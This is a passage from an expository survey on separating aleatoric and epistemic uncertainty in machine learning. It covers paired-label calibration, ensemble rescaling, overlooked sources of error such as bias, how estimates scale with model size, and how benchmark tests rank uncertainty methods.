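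### Two labels for each input

The argument against learning Q from labels assumes that each input comes with one label. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to show what a second label adds. In its example, a model can't tell a large group of scans apart and gives each patient a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half of the patients may clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not need one, but the model hasn't learned to tell them apart. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the labels are split evenly in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

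This is the two-toss calculation for coins applied to a group of inputs, so the share of matching pairs gives the variance of θ within the group. It also resolves the objection that probabilities cannot be observed. Each scan has one fixed θ, but θ varies among scans that the model treats alike, and pairs of labels can be used to measure this variation.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned the idea into a training method. The model learns to predict two independent labels for each input, and when it predicts the second, it can see the first. They compare this to a student who looks at a neighbour's answer. A student who knows the subject gains nothing by looking, so if seeing one label changes the model's prediction of the next, the model must have been missing something. For a label y, the size of the change gives a variance:

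V(y) = p(first is y) × [p(second is y, given that the first is y) − p(first is y)]

This is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12 for the fresh coin and 0.00025 for the worn coin, the same variances as before. But here the model learns the 2/3 from data on pairs, and nobody has to choose a prior.

How far V can be trusted depends on the model's calibration. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, a label is correct for 70% of the inputs where the model gives it a 70% probability. Johnson and colleagues call a model *second-order calibrated* if it also reports correctly how much the true probabilities vary within each such group. They prove that a model is second-order calibrated on single labels exactly when it is calibrated on pairs of labels. A pair can be treated as one label from a larger set, so the usual losses work for training on pairs.

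Their theorem also gives error bounds. If a calibrated model reports a variance V, the true probability is within √(V/β) of its forecast for at least a fraction 1 − β of inputs. For example, when the model forecasts 50% with a variance of 0.0001, the true probability is between 45.5% and 54.5% for at least 95% of those inputs.

Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, but when there are two possible labels, a held-out set of inputs, each labeled twice, can correct for this. For an input with true probability θ and forecast p, the two labels y₁ and y₂ (each 0 or 1) are independent, so the average of (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) is (θ − p)². If θ is 0.9 and p is 0.5, the product averages 0.16. The method divides these products by the model's variance estimates to calculate how much to enlarge the estimates. The corrected bounds require no assumptions about how the labels depend on the inputs, but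 they hold only on average over inputs, so nobody can tell for which inputs they fail.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The models had to predict what share of the people chose each label. They were first trained on other images with three human labels each, then trained further on half of the CIFAR-10H images and tested on the rest. All methods saw the same labels, but those not designed for pairs received the two labels in each pair as separate examples. The table gives each method's predicted squared error, its actual squared error, and the average mismatch between the two, all summed over the ten labels.

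| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| Evidential classifier | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

The ensemble, SNGP and the epinet all predicted errors that were at most a quarter of their actual size. The evidential classifier was far too confident, and its forecasts were also much worse. When Johnson and colleagues made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each image, the ensemble's actual error almost tripled to 0.148, but its predicted error was still 0.014. Pair prediction with SNGP predicted an error of 0.153, close to the actual error of 0.150. A pair predictor's variance includes errors that all members of an ensemble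 share.

In practice, the networks sometimes overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variance estimates, so Johnson and colleagues added a small penalty for negative estimates.

The same approach works when the output is a sentence. In one experiment, a small language model was trained to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with randomly chosen true statements. A statement's confidence score is its probability divided by its probability after the model is shown an expert making the same statement. If the model gives all ten digits equal probability, "it is 7" might have a probability of 0.1. Showing the model that an expert wrote this raises the probability towards 1, so the score is about 0.1. If the model instead puts all its probability on 7, split equally among ten ways of saying so, each statement also has a probability of 0.1, but showing the model one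 of them from an expert doesn't change its probability, so the score is 1. For a calibrated model, the share of false statements is at most 1 minus the average score.

Most of the samples obeyed this bound, but some scored above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed statements scored around 10,000. Even so, filtering by the score's distance from 1 kept more statements, with fewer false ones, than filtering by probability or by how often the model repeated the same meaning.

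### More than two labels

Pairs of labels give the mean and variance of θ within a group of inputs, but not the whole distribution. For example, a belief spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a belief split equally between 0.211 and 0.789 both have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. Both produce the same distribution of label pairs, but the average entropy is 0.721 bits for the first and 0.744 bits for the second.

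Ahdritz and colleagues call a predictor *higher-order calibrated* if the true label distributions of all inputs that receive the same Q are spread out exactly as Q describes. They prove, without assuming anything about the data, that the predictor's entropy-based aleatoric estimate then equals the average true entropy of those inputs. Its entropy-based epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of their true distributions from the group's mean.

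Nobody can observe the true distributions, so a weaker version of higher-order calibration uses k independent labels per input. Each set of k labels gives a rough estimate of θ, such as "3 of 5 said fox", and the predictor has to match the distribution of these estimates within each group. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration. As k grows, it approaches higher-order calibration, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. The error in a single observed proportion shrinks at the same rate. For an evenly split input, the observed share has a standard deviation of 0.35 with two labels, 0.16 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred.

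Some measures need far fewer labels. With k labels per input, the predictor gets the first k moments of θ approximately right (the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θᵏ). The Bayes risk under the Brier score depends only on θ and θ², so two labels are enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty for that loss. Shannon entropy needs more because it is not a polynomial in θ.

An ordinary calibrated classifier can also gain this property after training. The method groups inputs that receive the same forecast, then estimates the spread of θ in each group from inputs that have k labels each. However, the number of examples needed grows like the number of possible labels raised to the power k. With ten possible labels, this factor is 100 for k = 2 and 100,000 for k = 5.

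A predictor can be higher-order calibrated even if its groups aren't useful. In the mixed X-ray example, a predictor that ignored the scans and always answered "half are certain to need a cast, half are certain not to" would be perfectly higher-order calibrated. Its epistemic uncertainty would be 1 bit for every scan, which is correct because it doesn't use the scans. The guarantee also holds only if the inputs come from the same source as the calibration data and the labels are drawn independently. If two doctors learned the same mistaken rule, their agreement would make the model look knowledgeable.

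Repeated labels are easy to get when several people can annotate the same picture, or when a small model learns from a larger one that can answer the same question many times. But a patient's outcome happens only once, so it provides only one label. Ahdritz and colleagues regard this limit as unavoidable, because without repeated labels, nothing distinguishes the two kinds of X-ray group if the model can't tell the scans apart.

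### Rebalancing an ensemble afterwards

An existing ensemble can still be adjusted when there is only one label per input. The common method, temperature scaling, divides the scores behind a forecast by a constant, which raises or lowers the confidence of all forecasts together. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) argue that an ensemble can be too cautious about familiar inputs and too confident about unfamiliar ones, which a single constant cannot fix. Their method uses one constant, c₁, to divide every network's scores and another, c₂, to scale the differences between each network's scores and the ensemble's average.

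Suppose two networks give a label scores of 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.50 and average 0.69. Setting c₂ to 2 moves the scores to 3 and −1 and lowers the average probability to 0.61. If both networks had given a score of 1, the probability would stay at 0.73 for any value of c₂. So c₂ mainly affects inputs on which the networks disagree, while c₁ affects all inputs. JUCAL tries a grid of values for both constants and keeps the pair that gives the averaged forecast the lowest log loss on held-out examples.

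Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of fine-tuned language models that sort texts into categories. Compared with existing calibration methods, it reduced the log loss by up to 15% and the size of the sets of likely labels by up to 20%. Five networks adjusted with JUCAL could do better than fifty adjusted with temperature scaling. These are the largest gains, and Heiss and colleagues describe their paper as preliminary.

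CLEAR, by Azizi and colleagues, applies the idea to regression, where the forecast is an interval for a number. Part of the interval's width comes from noise and part from disagreement between models, and CLEAR scales each part by its own constant.

Neither method shows that the two parts are correct. JUCAL chooses its constants by the loss of the averaged forecast on single labels, and that loss cannot identify the spread of Q at any one input. In the example with scores of 2 and 0, leaving both constants at 1 gives an average of 0.69 with disagreement between the networks. Setting c₂ to 0 and c₁ to about 1.25 gives the same average with no disagreement. Held-out labels can distinguish between the two settings only because the same constants apply to every input and the networks disagree more on some inputs than on others. The split therefore depends on the assumption that the ensemble's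 disagreement is already proportional to its ignorance. If all the networks make the same mistake, there is no disagreement for c₂ to scale. CLEAR has the same weakness, because whether an interval contains the outcome depends on its total width, not on how much of that width the method attributes to noise.

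## What kinds of ignorance do the estimates miss?

Rescaling an ensemble's disagreement does not correct a mistake that all its members share. Suppose taxi trips between two addresses take 20 minutes on average, and three networks predict 14, 16 and 18 minutes. The variance of these predictions, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty in regression, is 2.67. But the ensemble's forecast is their average, 16 minutes, which is 4 minutes below the true average, so its squared error is 16.

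The aleatoric estimate is wrong too. A regression network usually outputs a predicted mean m and a predicted noise variance v, and training minimises the average of (y − m)²/(2v) + ½ log v over the outcomes y. For a given m, the best v is the average squared error,

v = σ² + (f − m)²

where f is the true mean and σ² the true noise variance. The three networks would therefore learn variances of 45, 25 and 13, which average 27.67, when the true noise is 9. A dispatcher who read these two estimates would blame the traffic and see little point in recording more trips. (The formula assumes that the network has not memorised its training labels. If it has, its training errors are small and v comes out too low.)

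### Five sources of error

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete". They distinguish five reasons, apart from noise, why a trained model can be wrong:

- *Approximation error*: no model in the chosen class matches the truth, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve.
- *Estimation bias*: training misses the best model in the class in a systematic way. The data are finite, and regularisation (early stopping, dropout and other ways of keeping a network from fitting noise) pulls every run in the same direction.
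- *Data uncertainty*: another training set of the same size would have given a different model.
- *Procedural uncertainty*: other random starting weights, or another order of examples, would have given a different model.
- *Distributional uncertainty*: conditions in use differ from those in the training data.

The first four appear in a bias-variance decomposition that holds for any strictly proper loss. Let p be the true distribution at an input, p̂ the forecast of a model trained on a random dataset with a random seed, and p̄ the central forecast of all such models. If D is the divergence that belongs to the loss, then

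expected loss = H_ℓ(p) + D(p, p̄) + E[D(p̄, p̂)]

For squared loss, p̄ is the ordinary average, and the three terms are the noise variance, the squared bias and the variance. For log loss, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and p̄ is the geometric mean of the forecasts, rescaled to sum to 1.

| Term | Sources | What second-order methods do with it |
|---|---|---|
| H_ℓ(p) | Noise in the labels | Estimate it, but with bias mixed in |
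| D(p, p̄) | Approximation error, estimation bias | Leave it out of the epistemic estimate |
| E[D(p̄, p̂)] | Data and procedural uncertainty | Capture part of it |

The last two terms add up to the expected regret. According to Paplhám and colleagues, scores such as mutual information estimate this regret. None of the terms accounts for distribution shift, because the formula assumes that p is the same in training and in use.

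For a numerical prediction ŷ, the variance splits further. If 𝒟 stands for the dataset and γ for everything random about training,

Var(ŷ) = E_𝒟[Var_γ(ŷ)] + Var_𝒟(E_γ[ŷ])

A model's predictions vary partly because of randomness γ in the training procedure and partly because of which dataset was sampled. All members of a deep ensemble train on the same dataset, so their spread estimates only the procedural variance, Var_γ, for that dataset. Adding members makes this estimate more precise but does not capture the variance from the data.

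### Testing the decomposition

To check this, Jiménez and colleagues needed a problem with a known answer. They drew inputs x between 0 and 1 and set

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

with a noise variance of x⁴. The curve goes through more than seven full cycles between x = 0 and x = 0.4, where there is almost no noise, and then changes smoothly while the noise grows. Only about 18% of the inputs fall below 0.4, so a training set of 100 examples has some 18 points there from which to learn seven cycles. For the reference distribution, the spread that retraining on fresh datasets and seeds would produce, they drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. They compared this with a deep ensemble of 10 networks trained on one dataset.

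On the left side, the ensemble's average missed the true curve, the aleatoric estimate was far above the real noise, and the epistemic estimate was low. The pattern was the same with training sets of 50, 100 and 500 examples. The networks were large enough to represent the curve, so Jiménez and colleagues attribute the error to regularisation. The ensemble's spread was close to the procedural part of the reference and below the reference's total.

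They ran the same comparison on New York taxi trips from 2016, predicting the logarithm of a trip's duration from 14 variables. With 1.2 million training trips, they could simulate new datasets by splitting the data into 100 separate subsets and training five networks on each. Every method then used 1% of the data. The table gives the average epistemic variance in both experiments.

| Method | Curve, 100 examples | Curve, 500 examples | Taxi trips |
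|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (data and procedural) | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0636 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | not tested |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
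| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a slower posterior sampler) | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

On the taxi data, training randomness (the procedural part) accounts for 0.0096 of the reference uncertainty and data variation for 0.0033, so the ensemble's estimate of 0.0083 fits the claim that it captures only training randomness. The estimate was below the full reference on 70% or 80% of the test trips (a figure caption and the text disagree). The results on the curve fit the claim less well. Training randomness outweighed data variation almost everywhere on the curve too, but the ensemble's estimate averaged 0.007 against a total of 0.041, so it probably misses much of the training randomness as well as the data variation.

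On the curve, bias was larger than the epistemic estimates. With 500 examples, the ensemble's predictions were off by 0.100 on average, so the average squared bias was at least 0.010, while the epistemic estimate was 0.004. On the taxi trips, the ensemble's average noise estimate almost matched the benchmark's "true" value, 0.1222 against 0.1218. But the benchmark value came from five similar networks trained on all 1.2 million trips, so it also counts any bias they kept as noise. Jiménez and colleagues found larger errors in the noise estimate on trips where the model was more biased. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, the benchmark paper that calls regret excess risk, also finds that common methods miss bias.

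### Estimates that shrink as networks grow

Epistemic estimates also change with the size of the network, in a direction that surprised several groups. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) expected more training data to lower epistemic uncertainty and more parameters to raise it, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, varying the width of the networks and the number of images.

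On MNIST, mutual information fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where Fellaji and Pennerath expected a peak. They call this region the hole. There, photographs of house numbers got lower epistemic scores than CIFAR-10's own test images, so the score was worse than guessing at spotting unfamiliar inputs. The same happened with small networks trained on many images. Monte Carlo dropout had similar problems.

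Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* that, under an exact posterior, one more label lowers the mutual information used to measure epistemic uncertainty, on average. The average drop equals the mutual information between the new label and the one to be predicted. For the fresh coin, the first toss gives 0.082 bits of information about the second, so epistemic uncertainty falls from 0.279 to 0.197 bits. Real networks sometimes violate this rule, so the cause must be the posterior approximation rather than mutual information itself.

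Moving to a wider network raised the estimate of model uncertainty in at most 17% of steps for deep ensembles, dropout and evidential networks. One remedy, a "conflictual" loss, makes each network in the ensemble slightly favour a different class, as if about one in 20 training labels were a fake example of that class. With this loss, the estimate rose with width in 96% to 100% of steps, without reducing accuracy. But the fake labels create the disagreement between the networks, so a higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Detection of unfamiliar images improved from 69% to 74% on CIFAR-10 and got slightly worse on MNIST.

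The second expectation is also open to question. The wider networks were more accurate, and if a network's regret falls, a good estimate of that regret should fall too. The first expectation does not always hold for real errors either. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used data with known label probabilities, so it could measure the true epistemic error. This error mostly fell as a power of the dataset size, but for one small architecture it rose sharply between about 2,000 and 10,000 images before falling again.

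Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes how averaging can hide disagreement between networks. If each member of an ensemble is itself the average of M networks, and single networks' predictions have variance V, the members' predictions have variance V/M. The members therefore agree more as M grows, whatever the input. Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and regrouped them, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Mutual information on house-number images fell steadily, and detection of those images as unfamiliar got somewhat worse, although the 24 networks were the same throughout. Part of the fall in mutual information comes from having fewer members, because the spread of S members is on average only (S − 1)/S of the full spread, so going from 24 members to two roughly halves it.

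Kirsch also hypothesizes that a wide network averages over many internal parts and so already behaves like an ensemble. To support this, he trained masks that cut ten smaller networks out of one wide one, and these recovered most of the mutual information of a real ensemble. But the training rewarded the masks for being different, so it may have created some of the disagreement among the smaller networks.

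Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved something close to it for a simpler model, in which a regression learns weights on D random features and D exceeds the number of training points N. The average of infinitely many such models equals a single model with infinitely many features. The variance among members is therefore the expected squared distance between a finite model and the infinite one, or how much the prediction would change with more capacity. For Gaussian features it is

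variance = r² × c / (D − N − 1)

where r² is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process at the input and c does not depend on the input. With 12 training points, going from 200 features to 2,000 cuts the variance by a factor of more than ten without any new data. It still ranks inputs as the Gaussian process would. For the features that real networks tend to have, Dern and colleagues show that even the ranking can differ.

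In their model, training starts with all the learned weights at zero. If the weights start at random values instead, part of the spread remains, because training does not change the weights in directions that the data do not constrain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) tested this with 20 examples, 60 weights and ensembles of 256. Away from the data, the ensemble's variance was proportional to the square of the starting weights' scale. It matched the true Bayesian variance only when that scale happened to equal the prior's.

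Later work mostly confirms the shrinkage. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters. Both estimates fell with size, and the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% in the largest, while accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images improved. The researchers also found an arithmetical cause. A small ensemble with low total uncertainty cannot have a high epistemic share. Suppose four networks out of five are certain of "cat" and the fifth gives it 90%. Aleatoric uncertainty is 0.094 bits and epistemic uncertainty is 0.048, so the epistemic share is 34%, the highest possible for five forecasts over two labels with that total. Large networks are more confident, so more of their forecasts have low totals. If there were fifty networks and only one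 gave 90%, the share would be 55%, and larger ensembles did have larger shares in the experiments. The researchers do not think this explains the whole decline.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies ensembles of networks that make predictions about graphs, such as road systems. Ensemble members with different weights computed nearly the same function, and they kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and errors grew. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) argues that predictive variance does not fully capture epistemic uncertainty in networks where many settings of the weights give the same function.

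The estimates shrink too fast if they shrink faster than the real errors. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that common uncertainty estimates follow power laws in model and dataset size. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, reply that such laws describe only the part of the error that an ensemble can reveal. They split the average regret of the ensemble's members into the spread among them and the regret of the pooled forecast. For the three taxi networks, this gives 18.67 = 2.67 + 16.

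Across several families of language models, disagreement scaled as the number of parameters raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, and the hidden error fell faster. For pairs of similar-sized Qwen models, the exponents were −0.118 and −0.276, so a model ten times larger has about 76% of the disagreement but only 53% of the hidden error. If disagreement made up a fifth of the smaller model's regret, it would make up about a quarter of the larger model's. This is consistent with the falling share in image classifiers, because that was a share of the total estimated uncertainty, which includes noise. However, the size of the hidden error depends on how inherently unpredictable text is, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to estimate.

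A penalty that rewards ensemble members for differing increased the spread, but mainly by making the individual models worse. Sharing the first half of training among members to save compute reduced the spread by about 63%, which is a bad sign for methods such as SWAG that explore only the area around one solution.

### Are the estimates at least lower bounds?

Large neural networks can approximate almost any function, so defenders of second-order methods can argue that approximation error should be small. Jiménez and colleagues agree, but estimation bias remains, as the oscillating curve showed. Defenders can also argue that bootstrapping should recover some of the variation between datasets, but in these experiments the bootstrap ensemble did no better than the ordinary ensemble.

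Models that predict errors, such as DEUP, are a stronger answer because they can detect shared mistakes. Jiménez and colleagues accept that such models are robust to bias and object mainly that they require a second model. A larger difficulty is that DEUP needs a separate estimate of the noise. On new trips, the squared error of the ensemble's 16-minute forecast would average about 25, and without a noise estimate we couldn't separate that into the 9 and the 16.

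For high-stakes uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking bias separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge, combining several methods, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. The estimates are lower bounds because they cover only part of the regret, but this holds only for methods that estimate that part correctly, and many in their table do not. With 100 examples on the curve, the Laplace approximation gave about a hundred times the reference variance and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about fifty times. The reference leaves out bias, but the average errors of these two methods, 0.13 and 0.18, are too small for bias to explain the difference. On the taxi trips, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's estimate was nine times too high and the Gaussian process's was five times too high. For a fair coin, evidential networks still give nonzero epistemic uncertainty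 after unlimited tosses, when it should be zero.

The bound is safer for a deep ensemble, at least near the training data, but it applies to the members' average error, not to the error of the averaged forecast that people use. If the three networks had predicted 19, 20 and 21 minutes, their variance would be 0.67 even though their average was exactly right. The spread measures the error that averaging removes. The remaining error comes from bias and from the particular training dataset, and the members' disagreement measures neither. A high ensemble estimate is a reason to look more closely at a forecast, but a low one is only weak evidence that the forecast is right.

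## Which tests show that an epistemic estimate is good?

The taxi example gave the true average journey time, so it was easy to see how far an estimate fell short of the real error. Ordinary test sets record only one label per input, so researchers can't work out the true probabilities or the regret from them. They instead judge an epistemic estimate by how useful it is for some task. In all the common tests, a method scores every input, and a fixed rule then acts on the inputs with the highest scores.

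In *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, a rule flags the inputs with the highest epistemic estimates, or scores, as unlike the training data. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. In *active learning*, people label the highest-scoring inputs from a large unlabelled pool, retrain the model, and repeat. The measure is the test accuracy averaged over the rounds. In *selective prediction*, the model abstains on the highest-scoring inputs. The measure is the area under the curve of its average loss on the remaining inputs against its coverage, the share of inputs it accepts.

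*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* provides the basis for a fourth test. Its predictor's loss is a fixed penalty if it abstains and its regret if it predicts, so it should abstain wherever its expected regret exceeds the penalty. Paplhám and colleagues turn this into a benchmark by plotting the average regret of the accepted inputs against coverage. They rescale the area under this curve so that 0 is the best possible ordering and 1 is a random one. Suppose three inputs have regrets of 0, 0.1 and 0.8. Accepting them in that order gives running averages of 0, 0.05 and 0.3. If a score swaps the last two, the running averages are 0, 0.4 and 0.3, and the rescaled area is 0.64.

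### The best possible score for each test

In selective prediction with three inputs, the loss on the first accepted input counts in all three running averages, so its total weight is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. The loss on the second has a weight of 0.83, and the loss on the third 0.33. The sum of the averages is smallest when the inputs with the lowest expected loss are accepted first, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* proves this for any number of inputs. The ideal score is therefore the total risk, which is the Bayes risk plus the regret. By the same argument, with regret in place of loss, the ideal score for the regret test is the regret.

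Total risk and regret can rank inputs in opposite orders. Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on a blurred photo, and a classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5. Under log loss, its total risk is 1 bit and its regret is 0. On a sharp photo that everyone calls a cat, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. Its total risk is 0.86 bits, all of it regret. Selective prediction should therefore drop the blurred photo first, while the regret test should drop the sharp one first.

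An OOD detector with a limit on false alarms should first flag the kinds of input that give the most catches per false alarm. For example, if striped pictures make up 1% of the familiar images and 20% of the unfamiliar ones, flagging them all catches 20% of the unfamiliar images with a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector should therefore rank inputs by p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the density of x among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no other score does better than this ratio, which doesn't depend on the labels.

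The ideal score for active learning, when buying a single label, is the *expected error reduction*:

R(D) − E_y[R(D ∪ {(x, y)})]

Here R(D) is the average loss, over future inputs, of a model trained on D. The Bayes risk is the same before and after retraining, so it cancels, leaving the expected fall in regret across all inputs. Suppose a learner must forecast tosses of several coins under the Brier score. One coin has never been tossed and will supply 1% of the future tosses. Another has landed heads once and tails once and will supply 50%. Their expected regrets are 0.167 and 0.1, respectively, and one more toss of each would lower these to 0.111 and 0.08. Weighted by how often each coin comes up, the gains are about 0.0006 and 0.01. Tossing the better-known coin therefore lowers overall expected regret 18 times as much.

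Computing this score exactly would require retraining a network for every candidate input and every possible label. A Bayesian learner can instead choose the input whose label it expects to be most informative about the model's parameters. The ideal score is then the mutual information, which is also the expected regret under log loss, so the two aims coincide here. But this holds only when choosing one label at a time. Ten nearly identical images may all score highly, although labelling one makes the other nine almost redundant.

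| Test | Action on high-scoring inputs | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Flag as unfamiliar | Ratio of input densities |
| Active learning | Ask people for a label | Expected error reduction |
| Selective prediction | Abstain | Total risk |
| Regret test | Abstain | Regret |

Paplhám and colleagues adapted the oscillating curve from the previous section so that they could calculate the ideal score for every test. The noise is again largest at the right end, but training points are now also very scarce around x = 0.4. They fitted a model to 50 points and used each score to select a fifth of the inputs. The inputs selected for selective prediction were in the noisy region, those for the regret test were where the fitted curve was wrong, and those for OOD detection were where there were few training points. Selective prediction and the regret test shared about two fifths of their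 selected inputs. Selective prediction shared at most 2% with any remaining test, and no other pair of tests shared more than about half.

### Unfamiliar inputs and ignorance

OOD detection is the most common stand-in for a direct test of epistemic uncertainty, because a model's epistemic uncertainty should be highest on inputs unlike any in its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't be expected to detect unfamiliar inputs. For example, a classifier trained to separate cats from dogs doesn't need features that distinguish animals from aeroplanes, so it may confidently classify an aeroplane as a dog if the aeroplane has the features that set dogs apart from cats. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs.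 The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a standard detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Predictions for familiar inputs can also be uncertain. Many photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, show several objects, so the right label can be unclear. Scores based on a classifier's uncertainty about the label separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

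Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty can be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs even if it leaves out ambiguity, as it is supposed to. It vanishes as training data accumulate, but unfamiliar inputs remain possible. Using the Laplace approximation, they fitted a Bayesian last layer for three classes on a trained network's features, then added more and more training images. Detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching that of a network with no epistemic estimate.

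That argument is strongest when the familiar data can determine a model's few parameters, as with a single layer on fixed features. A flexible enough model can stay uncertain away from its data, just as a learner who tosses one coin a million times learns nothing about a separate coin. More data can also improve the features. Li and colleagues accept that larger models and larger training sets reliably raise detection scores. But on a difficult set of unfamiliar images, even a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, using the features of their largest model, had an AUROC below 0.95.

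Another problem is that the regret may not exist for an unfamiliar input. An aeroplane has no true distribution over "cat" and "dog", so the forecast has nothing to be wrong about. The regret does exist for a cartoon of a cat, and it is low if the classifier copes well with cartoons. A good epistemic estimate should then be low too, but a low estimate would be scored as a miss on an OOD benchmark that includes cartoons. The two aims can also conflict in training. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a varied set of extra images, detection improved on most benchmarks that used new classes, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

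### Fourteen methods, four rankings

Methods used to be hard to compare fairly because each came with its own code and evaluation. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python package that converts existing models into second-order predictors, computes the uncertainty measures and runs the standard tests. The package covers around 20 methods (*One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty*, Munich Center for Machine Learning, 2026). Paplhám and colleagues took fourteen methods from it, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, SNGP, DDU and evidential networks.

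The regret test required images that many people had labelled. One source was CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels per image. The eight DCIC datasets, which cover subjects such as microscopy, plankton and trees, have several per image, and APPA-REAL has several guesses at the age of each person photographed. The share of people who chose each label served as its true probability. For OOD detection on CIFAR-10, the "near" images came from CIFAR-100 and the "far" ones from collections of digits, textures and places.

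The table gives the rank correlation between the methods' orderings on two tests, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. Regret is measured with log loss in the first two columns and with absolute error for ages. The DCIC figures are medians that exclude three datasets where the regret ranking was unstable.

| Pair of tests | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and near OOD detection | 0.18 | not tested | 0.64 |
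| Regret and far OOD detection | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The last row shows that random variation between runs can't explain the low figures on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL. But with only fourteen methods, a correlation has to exceed 0.53 to differ significantly from zero, so 0.18 doesn't rule out a moderate relation. The evidence that 0.18 differs from 0.96 is much stronger. Near and far OOD detection also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.92 on CIFAR-10H.

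Some of the individual placings on CIFAR-10H are far apart:

| Method | Far OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 6th | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| SWAG | 12th | 4th | 2nd | 2nd |
| DDU | 1st | 13th | 5th | 5th |
| Deep ensemble | 2nd | 1st | 7th | 8th |

On DCIC, where the comparison included a fifteenth method, DDU had the best average detection score and came fourteenth on regret.

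The evidential network's first place should be interpreted with caution, because its forecasts had the largest regret area of all fourteen before rescaling. The rescaling removes this disadvantage so that only the ordering is judged, and a method that forecasts poorly can have regret that is easy to rank. For example, if a network is too cautious about clear images, its regret is largest wherever its own forecast is least confident. Evidential networks also had the best regret ordering on seven of the eight DCIC datasets when the methods trained on one label per image, but on none when they trained on the shares of votes.

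The choice of loss matters almost as much as the choice of test. If a photo is a cat with probability 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55, the regret is 0.42 bits under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score. The regret is zero if only the chosen label counts, because the model still picks "cat". On CIFAR-10H, the regret rankings under log loss and the Brier score had a correlation of only 0.42, and the evidential network fell from first to thirteenth.

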